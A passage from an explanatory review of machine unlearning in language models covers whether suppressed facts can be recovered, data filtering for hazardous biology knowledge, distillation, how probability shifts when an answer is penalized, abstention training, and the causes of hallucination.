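Deeb and Roger got a different result on their fourth dataset, which consisted of invented names and birth years. They fine-tuned the model on these facts and then applied unlearning. RMU again left most of the information in place, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, which is close to complete loss because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names mistakenly appeared twice with different birthdays, and the information did come back. Correcting the mistake reversed the finding. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to undo. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, where the facts to be forgotten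 also come from fine-tuning, make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

A larger study of invented personal data had less encouraging results. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made up 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned two models until they could recite all of it. They then applied five unlearning methods and audited the results with full access to each model. After one form of gradient ascent, a model answered questions about the postcodes it was meant to forget with nonsense and appeared to have lost all of them, but the audit recovered nearly 97%.

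That run covered the postcodes of only five people, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. Hu and colleagues' control is more convincing. They trained another model on the same data without the forget set and audited it in the same way. Its scores for postcodes and insurance numbers did not change, and its scores for blood types and birth years moved only slightly, as expected from guessing. The private details that the audit found in the unlearned models must therefore have come from their weights.

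One of the five methods trains the model to decline questions about the forget set, for example by saying "I don't know". The next table gives its error scores on one of the two models. A score of 0% means that every value came out correctly.

| Information | Error when asked directly | Error under audit |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
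| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

The model had learned to decline but still held most of the data. NPO did better under the audit, though partly because it had hidden less to begin with. When the researchers asked directly for birth years, its error was only 55%. For postcodes and insurance numbers, a broader audit of the NPO model was still more accurate than random guessing.

Deeb and Roger could not recover invented birthdays after a form of gradient ascent, but Hu and colleagues could. The models and the training differed, so both results may be right. But Deeb and Roger warn that their test can miss information if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts would then not restore the others. To check one artificial case of this kind, they stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second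 half, so the facts were certainly still there. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35% and returned to 83% after retraining. Still, the test can show that information remains much more reliably than it can show that it has been removed.

How much this matters depends on what access people have to the model. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Suppression may be enough for a chatbot that people can only send questions to, but it is a poor defense for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and train them further.

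### Keeping the material out of the weights

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, the alternative is to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and left text about dual-use biology out of the data for some of them. Their filter first checked documents for technical terms from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. More than 91% of the pretraining documents passed this check. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest, 8.42% of the documents. The milder version did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

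The filtered models did about as well as chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options. They did somewhat better when they could see the options, perhaps because a model can often rule out bad options without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology.

They then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats, to see how quickly the models would learn what had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. In one respect this is a harder test than the retraining test, because the new text contains the missing knowledge itself. With enough of that text, any capable model would presumably learn the subject, but filtering increases the amount of training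 needed.

An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives more direct evidence of what the weights hold. It compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge, but the circuit breaking soon stopped working. That text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models about biological threats, so the knowledge must have been in their weights throughout.

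The filtered models lacked dangerous facts but could still use them when they appeared in the prompt, for example in search results, because the models kept the general ability to read a text and apply it. Circuit breaking gave some protection here, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with information supplied in the prompt. Similarly, a chatbot can still use private data missing from its training if it can search for that data.

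#### How much a filter catches

Anthropic's experiment had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without them. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model did not score significantly worse on any of the harmless tests, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose.

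Two thirds of the measurable knowledge therefore remained. The difference from *Deep Ignorance* does not show that one filter is better, because the models and tests differed, and a model that starts only 8.7 points above chance has little knowledge to lose. The aims also differed: O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues reported a setting that did not harm useful abilities. A more aggressive filter would mainly have made their model worse at chemistry and biology.

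Their work also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. They compared classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best one was a large model that followed written instructions, and it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model ended up knowing slightly more about weapons than with no filtering at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the artificial ones. (They also propose filtering out text that describes how an AI system could misbehave.)

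#### Planning for deletion during training

When a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. Selective gradient masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), is meant to limit that damage. Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Training on an example labeled as part of that subject changes only the reserved weights. After training, the developer deletes those weights, which ideally removes the model's knowledge of the subject.

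Unlike a filter, this method also affects how the model learns from unlabeled examples. These examples could change any of the weights, but the researchers found that they mostly changed the reserved ones. A plausible explanation is that the reserved weights already handle the subject, so further learning about it happens there. An earlier form of the technique, gradient routing, removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering when some of the labels were wrong. Tests of the new method used biology as the unwanted subject and compared the method with two filters. One left out only biology articles, and the other also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

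Gradient masking fixes the location of knowledge beforehand, which also avoids the problem of having to find it in a finished model. Ren and colleagues mention an experiment in which changing randomly chosen weights produced unlearning as good as changing the weights that supposedly held the knowledge. If that result is general, nobody can rely on finding the right weights after training. However, gradient masking requires the developer to decide before training starts what to delete, as does SISA, the older scheme that trains separate components on separate portions of the data.

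#### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

Distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), can be applied later. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested what should be an ideal case of unlearning. They trained a model that had an unwanted ability to imitate a second model that had never been trained on the relevant material. A few steps of further training still reversed the forgetting. But when they trained a student with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned model, the student learned the wanted behavior without the unwanted ability.

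This is a problem for any standard that compares only outputs, including the usual comparison with a model that never saw the forget set. Lee and colleagues trained a model directly to match such outputs, and the ability still remained in its weights. By contrast, the student that started from random weights never had the ability, because it could have learned it only from a teacher whose outputs no longer showed it.

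Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also propose a compromise called UNDO. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, which damages the weights without fully wiping them, and then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. They report that this made unlearning harder to reverse on the WMDP questions too. Many developers already distill large models into smaller ones, so they could apply unlearning first with little extra compute. Of the methods described here, distillation looks the most practical for a model that already exists, though it still depends on an unlearning step that suppresses the right knowledge.

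### Secrets, inferable knowledge and skills

The methods work best on an isolated secret. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another person's, or from a date of birth. The number can't be inferred from the permitted text, so a filter that catches every copy is enough. Finding every copy may be hard, as OpenAI's lack of an index of people in its training data suggests, but the developer knows what to look for. It is also easy to check whether the secret is gone, because there is exactly one right answer.

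A model can often infer hazardous knowledge from permitted material such as ordinary chemistry, so preventing the inference means losing some useful material too. RMU, for example, damaged knowledge of ordinary virology, and the strict filter in the gradient masking tests removes four subjects to get rid of one. The WMDP researchers did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were not sure that the gain in safety would justify the loss. The problem probably grows as models get better at reasoning, because they can reconstruct more from what remains. If so, a filter that keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model with 6.9 billion parameters may not be enough for a much larger one.

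It is even harder to test whether a skill has been removed. *The WMDP Benchmark* mostly measures knowledge, and acknowledges that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to build a weapon. The retraining test cannot measure skills either, because it depends on unrelated facts, whereas practice on one programming task helps with the next. If a model became good at programming again after practice, nobody could tell whether it had recovered an old skill or learned a new one. Deeb and Roger therefore left out the WMDP questions that required a skill, such as working out which inputs would make a piece of code return a given value.

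Filtering would probably not remove a skill completely either. If a developer left every text about cyberattacks out of the training data, the model would not know particular attack tools. But hacking also requires reading code, finding errors and working through long problems, and ordinary training in programming improves all of these abilities. By the source test, only part of the skill counts as learned content, because no forget set specific to hacking would remove these general abilities. Removing them would probably make the model worse at programming.

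## What a model says once an answer is suppressed

Many unlearning methods leave content in a model's weights, but a chatbot's user sees only the output. When training suppresses an answer, that answer's probability shifts to other replies, which may be better or may be new mistakes.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a user asks a model for a person's birthday, and treat each possible reply as a single option. Four wrong dates have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, "I don't know" has 0.02, and many other replies share the remaining 0.08. If we remove the most likely date, we have to divide the other probabilities by 0.70 so that they add up to one again. "I don't know" rises from 0.02 to only about 0.029. The second date rises to about 0.36 and becomes the most likely reply, so the user will probably get another wrong date.

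Removing all four dates raises the probability of "I don't know" further, but only to 0.02/0.10, or 0.20. The remaining 0.80 goes to replies that used to be rare, and many of those may also be wrong dates.

Suppression works much better when the right answer is already a strong alternative. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 0.55, Canberra 0.40 and everything else 0.05. Removing Sydney raises Canberra to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. The model now usually answers correctly, even though suppression didn't supply the right answer.

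#### What a training step does

Rescaling is a simplification, because an actual training step does not treat the remaining answers equally. For each option $k$, a model computes a number called a logit, $z_k$, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Taking the logarithm for the answer $y$ that we want to suppress gives $\log p(y) = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative with respect to each logit is

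$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} 1 - p(y) & \text{if } k = y \\ -p(k) & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$

Gradient ascent, the reversed training step from earlier sections, lowers $\log p(y)$ by moving every logit against this derivative. With a step size of $\eta$, the changes are

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p(y)), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,p(k) \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

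Suppressing $y$ lowers its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. This differs from the simple rescaling above, which would occur if only $y$'s logit fell. In the birthday example, the second date's logit rises 12.5 times as much as that of "I don't know".

The next table shows the result of applying this step to the most likely date three times, with $\eta = 1$. The calculation assumes that the 0.08 probability for other replies is spread over so many replies that their logits hardly change.

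| Reply | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Complete removal by rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized date | 0.300 | 0.151 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Second date | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.393 | 0.455 | 0.357 |
| Third date | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.277 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Fourth date | 0.150 | 0.176 | 0.184 | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| "I don't know" | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Other replies | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.114 |

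After three steps, "I don't know" is less likely than it was at the start. The reason is visible in the formula for a small step, which changes the probability of any other answer $k$ by approximately

$$\frac{\Delta p(k)}{p(k)} \approx \eta\left[p(k) + p(y) - \sum_j p(j)^2\right]$$

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent replies would be the same, so it is large when a few answers dominate. An unlikely answer becomes more likely only while the penalized one is still fairly likely. In the example, the sum starts at about 0.22, which is less than the combined probability of the penalized date (0.30) and "I don't know" (0.02), so "I don't know" becomes slightly more likely. By the second step, the penalized date has dropped to 0.15 while the sum remains about 0.22, so "I don't know" starts to become less likely.

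When training penalizes an answer, the most likely alternative becomes more probable and all the others become less probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and it is stronger when the penalized answer is already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole passages.

Training adjusts weights, each of which affects many logits, so the outcome can differ from the account above, which treats logits as directly adjustable. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens in two models trained only to avoid their own wrong answers. Probability still shifted toward the most likely token, though more slowly than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's remedy is to apply a stronger penalty only when the penalized token is itself the most likely one, since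 that spreads probability out. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also limits squeezing, because its updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely.

Another option is to improve the alternatives before suppressing an answer. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) show in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* that when several continuations are about equally likely, penalizing one moves its probability mainly to the others. They first fine-tune a model on several correct solutions to each problem, so that the probability moves to other sound approaches. This fine-tuning is new learning, which the suppression then uses.

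### Training on wrong answers only

Reinforcement learning on mathematics offers a direct test of what suppression can do. Normally a program marks the model's answers right or wrong, and training uses both kinds. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tried each half of this separately. When they trained on wrong answers only, the model never received a reward for a right one. (The marks still carried information from outside the model, much as the package registry did in the work on invented software packages.)

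The experiment used 7,500 competition problems, and the model wrote eight answers to each. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on separate test problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 256 attempts succeeds.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
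| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both (a standard method, PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

On a single attempt, penalizing mistakes achieved nearly as much as full training. The last column suggests that this worked because the model could already solve almost every problem at least once in 256 attempts, so probability removed from wrong answers could move to right ones. Some of those successes are probably lucky, but luck alone is unlikely to produce 96.9%. Training only on right answers narrowed the range of solutions, so the model solved fewer problems over many attempts.

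Zhu and colleagues explain the result with almost the same derivation as above. They start from $p(y)$ instead of $\log p(y)$, which multiplies every change by $p(y)$ but leaves the shares of the rival answers the same. They conclude that penalizing wrong answers refines what a model already knows.

An experiment with a second model, Qwen3-4B, supports this. It can reason at length before answering or skip the reasoning. With the long reasoning, it solved 94.5% of the test problems. After training only on wrong answers, it solved 94.0% with the reasoning mode switched off. The model already had the ability, but training only on right answers failed to bring it out.

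#### An unfamiliar task

If suppression only brings out existing abilities, it should fail on a task that the model can hardly do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this with two general-purpose models on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of artificial logic puzzles. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic |
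|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Both | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |

Training that only penalized wrong answers improved Qwen almost as much as full training on MATH500, but it did not help on the puzzles. Suppression could bring out an answer the model already favored, but it did not teach an unfamiliar skill. The puzzles resemble the birthday example, in which penalizing one wrong answer mostly makes another wrong answer more likely.

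The model's score rose from 1.5 to 24.8 when training reinforced only the few correct answers it happened to produce, without showing it any worked solutions to the puzzles. Reinforcement made these occasional successes more common, but they were too rare to benefit when training penalized the wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model can already do a task, measured by whether it succeeds at least once in many attempts. A rival explanation is memorization. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 21% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the test. But training on wrong answers alone also helped where Wu and colleagues found no sign of memorization. On a set of puzzles about unfamiliar mathematical operations, it raised Llama's score from 60.4 to 67.2, while full training raised it to 76.0.

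Their explanation does not fit every figure. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet training on wrong answers alone raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 from full training. Familiarity is probably a matter of degree. The SynLogic result is the clearest because the model's score started so close to zero.

#### How far the mathematical result extends

Zhu and colleagues report that performance drops noticeably if training on wrong answers continues for hundreds of steps. They avoided the decline by including right answers at a tenth of the usual weight. Most of their experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size.

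In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found the benefit in only one. Training on wrong answers alone helped Qwen2.5-7B-Math, though less than full training. It damaged the reasoning of a second model, which had learned mathematics by imitating a stronger one. A third, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress and eventually produced strings of garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became likely enough to appear.

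The squeezing effect favors the strongest remaining answer, so by itself it would not be expected to produce garbled text. Squeezing and garbled text can occur at different stages or in different models, and neither makes a model tend to admit ignorance. The experiments also had a program that could check every answer, which is rarely available for ordinary factual questions.

### Can erasing a false fact bring back the true one?

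Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested whether unlearning false statements would restore a fact that the model knew before those statements displaced it. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth, and trained Llama 3 on 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts. They then applied unlearning to those passages, without giving the model the true facts.

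The original model got 65.8% of the facts right. In the most damaging run, the false passages lowered this to 44.5%. NPO almost fully restored accuracy, to 63.9%, but gradient ascent lowered it from 44.5% to 38.0%. A third method, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from what they were before unlearning, left accuracy almost unchanged at 44.7%.

Rezaei and colleagues also looked at the facts that the model knew before it saw the false passages and got wrong afterward. The next table shows what happened to these facts in a run with slightly less damage.

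| Method | True answer came back | Different wrong answer | Same false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| Pushing predictions away | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Gradient ascent replaced about two thirds of the false answers with new false ones. It also made the model wrong on 32% of the facts it had still answered correctly after training on the false passages, compared with 4% for NPO. All three methods would have scored highly on a test that only checked whether the original false answer was gone.

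NPO's success resembles the Canberra example, since the true fact was apparently still a strong alternative. Consistent with this, the model usually recovered the kinds of fact it had known well, such as citizenship and languages spoken, but seldom recovered causes of death or awards, which it had known less reliably.

Rezaei and colleagues found that gradient ascent raised the probability of random but plausible answers. The logit calculation does not explain why the method did so badly, since strong rivals should have gained under gradient ascent too. The most likely cause is damage to weights that the true facts also depend on. Most of the passages mixed the false statements with true ones about other subjects, and gradient ascent penalized both. When the researchers limited the forget set to the false statements, accuracy after gradient ascent rose from 38.0% to 48.2%. The third method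 improved from 44.7% to 58.7%, while NPO hardly changed.

The experiment may make recovery look easier than it usually is. Both the training on falsehoods and the unlearning changed only a small set of weights that the researchers had added to the model. The original weights, which held the true facts, did not change. When training changes all the weights, it may overwrite part of what the model knew.

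Recovery also failed when the corruption was broader. The researchers replaced common names in encyclopedia passages with the names of five of the famous people. Every statement about anyone called John, for example, became a statement about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on these five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

Erasing false content can correct a factual error if the model still holds the right answer and the developer can identify the false text. Many factual errors do not meet both conditions. When a model invents a person's birthday, for example, it may not hold the correct date, and the developer may be unable to identify any false text to erase.

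### Invented answers about erased subjects

Often the forget set contains everything the model knows about a subject, so after unlearning the model has no true answer left to give. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked where Evelyn Desmet, one of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, was born. The original model answered Brussels. After a form of unlearning that subtracts the logits of a small model trained on the forgotten material, it answered London. After gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, it produced a fragment about a lonely survivor on a ruined Earth.

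A model that had never read about Desmet might well guess too, so answering London is not necessarily a failure. The method that gave that answer scored 0.89 on a measure of similarity to such a model, the highest in the comparison, while the method that Tan and colleagues propose scored only 0.17. They argue that the measure is unsuitable where false answers do harm. That seems right if the aim is an honest chatbot, but someone who wants proof that their data no longer influences the model would still have reason to use the measure.

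#### Attention shifting

The proposed method, attention shifting, works on the step at which a model combines information from different words. Attention is a set of weights, computed anew for each text, that determines how much each word influences the processing of another. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$, the method aims for

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(1 - \lambda m_j)}{\sum_{j'} a_{ij'}\,(1 - \lambda m_{j'})}$$

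$m_j$ is 1 for words that carry the facts to be forgotten and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. To find the important words, the researchers hide each word in turn and measure how the model's uncertainty changes. Suppose "hairdresser" receives 0.6 of the attention in a sentence about an author's father, and the other words receive 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.9$, its share falls to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13, and the other words receive the rest.

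Tan and colleagues add about 12 million adjustable weights to the model and train them to produce this pattern on the forget set. On the retain set, they train the same weights to slightly strengthen attention to important words, which protects the model's other knowledge.

In an evaluation judged by GPT-4, the model reportedly neither reproduced the forgotten facts nor hallucinated when asked the original questions. It hallucinated 5% to 7% of the time when the questions were reworded or had noise added. When asked where Desmet was born, the model replied, "Nobody knows."

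The training objective targets attention patterns and contains no examples of abstention, so this reply is some evidence that suppression alone can lead to abstention. But the judge counted only coherent false statements as hallucinations, not garbled text. In another example, the model began to answer a question about an author's birth and drifted into nonsense. A hallucination rate of zero therefore does not show how often the model said it did not know. Tan and colleagues describe their method as suppression, not complete removal.

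### Training the model to say "I don't know"

A developer can train the model to abstain on the forget set instead of hoping that abstention emerges. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses the reply "No idea" as the training target for every forgotten question. "Don't know that" worked as well, so the exact wording matters little.

This shifts the lost probability to a refusal, but the model may also decline questions it should still answer. To measure this, the researchers took 400 questions on topics close to the forgotten ones and asked each in ten wordings. The model declined or repeated fragments of a refusal in 4.2% of its 4,000 replies. The rate varied by topic. It was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

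Reinforcement learning can refine this boundary, but it runs into the same problem as in the birthday example. According to *RULE* (2025), pretrained models refuse so rarely on their own that reinforcement learning has no refusals to reward. Its method therefore trains the model on example refusals first, then uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals on the forget set and informative answers on the retain set.

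Later work varies the training examples. *Replay What Matters* (2026) trains refusals on both incomplete passages from the forgotten text and questions about it, and uses reinforcement learning to cover other wordings. *ASRU* (2026) deals with models that process images as well as text. It first changes the model's activations to produce refusals, which also makes the model decline some questions it should still answer. It then trains on pairs of similar questions, one from the forget set and one from the retain set, to teach the model to tell them apart.

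*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that a model whose accuracy drops may have become worse at answering questions without learning to recognize which ones it should decline. A good test would measure both whether the model has forgotten a fact and whether it has learned when to refuse.

The trained reply is also tied to particular topics. A model that learns to answer "No idea" about the Cod Wars may still invent people's birthdays. It may also still know the answers it declines to give, as Hu and colleagues' audit showed for private data. Training on a fixed list of forgotten topics cannot teach a model to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

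### Calibration after unlearning

Unlearning can change a model's confidence as well as its answers. Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, measured this on a version of TOFU with four options per question. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to the option it picks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the fictitious authors and then had it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

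The table shows results for the authors the model was supposed to remember. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is like NPO but also trains the model toward a replacement reply.

| Model | Calibration error, 1% forgotten | Calibration error, 10% forgotten | Accuracy, 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.040 | 0.039 | 69.4% |
| Trained without the forgotten authors | 0.047 | 0.038 | 63.9% |
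| Gradient ascent | 0.032 | 0.209 | 23.5% |
| Gradient difference | 0.026 | 0.133 | 47.6% |
| NPO | 0.029 | 0.101 | 52.7% |
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.052 | 48.3% |

Shukla and Modi's conclusion that unlearned models stay well calibrated while their accuracy drops holds when the model forgets 1% of the authors and largely holds for DPO at 10%, but it does not hold for the other methods at 10%. Their calibration error is about two and a half to five times what it was before unlearning. After gradient ascent, the model did no better than guessing, yet its confidence differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Confidence in the most probable of four options cannot be below 25%, so most of this error must be overconfidence.

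DPO's better result may be due to its replacement reply, since the three methods that made the model badly calibrated lack one. That would fit the work on flattery, where specifying a replacement also mattered. But the result comes from one model on one benchmark, and DPO lowered accuracy about as much as gradient difference did.

Shukla and Modi's main concern is that a model with low calibration error can still choose answers for poor reasons. They checked whether the words that most influenced each choice were merely associated with a particular option across the dataset. One model relied on "does" and "about" instead of the author's name. With 10% of the authors forgotten, the share of choices influenced by such words was 85% before unlearning and 92.5% after. However, it was 90% in the model trained without those authors, so unlearning itself accounts for little of the rise. The figures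 also differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a sample of only 40 questions.

Their results for models that had never seen the forgotten authors are more informative. Before any fine-tuning, Llama answered 27% of the questions about the authors in the 10% forget set correctly, close to chance, with a calibration error of 0.497. It was confident even though it did not know the answers. After fine-tuning on the other 90% of authors, its calibration error on the same questions fell to 0.083 and its accuracy rose to 59%, although it had still never read about the authors in the forget set. The wording of the options must therefore have given many answers away, which probably helped its calibration too. The improvement nonetheless came from additional training on other material. The test offered no "I don't know" option, so it cannot show whether any of these models would have abstained.

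## Which hallucinations can be forgotten

A chatbot may repeat a false claim from a website, make up a birthday, or get a familiar fact wrong because of how someone phrased the question. Users see a confident false statement in all three cases, but the causes differ, and only some involve something a developer can remove.

### Three causes of false statements

A learned falsehood, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, comes from the training text. Kalai and colleagues call such errors "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training already reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Because the model learned the falsehood, forgetting can remove it. In the RESTOR experiment, for example, unlearning false passages about famous people brought back many of the true facts.

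The model guesses when it lacks the answer to a question and produces a plausible one anyway, as it did with Kalai's birthday. This can happen even if every sentence in the training text is true.

A lapse is an error about a fact the model has learned. The model answers one version of a question correctly and another version wrongly. Suppression is more likely to work on lapses than on guesses because the right answer is usually a strong alternative, as in the example of Canberra and Sydney.

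A few errors have other causes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, partly because it processes tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The error involved no false text to delete and no missing fact, so DeepSeek-V3 needed a better procedure.

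*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), which proposes a measure of honesty about uncertainty, classifies hallucinations differently. It takes three causes of hallucination from an earlier survey: factual gaps, outdated knowledge and failures of reasoning. It adds a fourth case, in which a model makes up a value that is missing from a document it was given. A developer could remove outdated knowledge, because the model learned it, but the user would still need the new fact.

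### Telling guesses from lapses

A wrong answer can look the same to a user whether the model was guessing or knew the right answer and slipped. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate the two cases in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from two trivia collections, and collected six answers to each question. They assumed that a model knew the answer if all six were right and didn't know it if none were. They left out questions with one to five right answers.

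They then repeated the questions each model knew, putting different text before them. The table shows how often the models now got these questions wrong. Each range covers the three models and both collections.

| Text before the question | Known answers that came out wrong |
|---|---|
| A request for factual, precise answers | 4% to 12% |
| A request for help in the voice of some character | 4% to 13% |
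| A story with typing errors about a student who only needs to pass a test | 4% to 14% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 11% to 24% |

Even asking for accuracy caused some lapses. One model correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but put it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for factual answers.

Simhi and colleagues next tried to correct both kinds of error by adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text. This fixed 9% to 51% of the lapses but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the guesses, which is strong evidence that the two kinds of error differ. The figure for lapses is harder to interpret because the researchers had selected those questions for the model's failure under one particular prompt, so almost any change of prompt might have recovered some answers. A very similar instruction had also caused some of the lapses.

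The sorting is also rough, because a model that fails six times may still have the answer somewhere in its weights. The experiments on recovering unlearned facts showed this for other material. Simhi and colleagues found that changing settings such as the number of attempts produced similar labels.

For guesses, they recommend consulting an outside source or abstaining. For lapses, they suggest that better prompts or changes to the model's internal computation may bring out the right answer. Unlearning could do this too, but a list of wrong answers would not be enough. "The Pacific" is wrong for the Java Trench but right for the Mariana Trench, so training would have to weaken the link between a particular question and a particular answer, across many wordings of the question.

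### Why models guess even after error-free training

Kalai and colleagues show that clean training data would not prevent a model from guessing. They assume that every statement in the training text is true and still derive a minimum rate of false statements in the output.

The argument concerns models that pretraining has fitted well to the full range of text that people write. A model could avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting random passages from an error-free training set, but it would be a poor model of language because its output would look nothing like that range.

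#### From generating statements to judging them

The central idea is that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible false ones. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a statement $x$ in the kind of text the model trains on, and $\hat{p}(x)$ its probability under the model. Now build a test in which half the statements come from that text, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. Use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

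$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the test it misjudges. The term $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of accepted statements, is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The inequality follows from looking at the judge's two kinds of mistake:

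1. Each false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The share of false statements it accepts is therefore no larger than the model's total probability of generating one of them.
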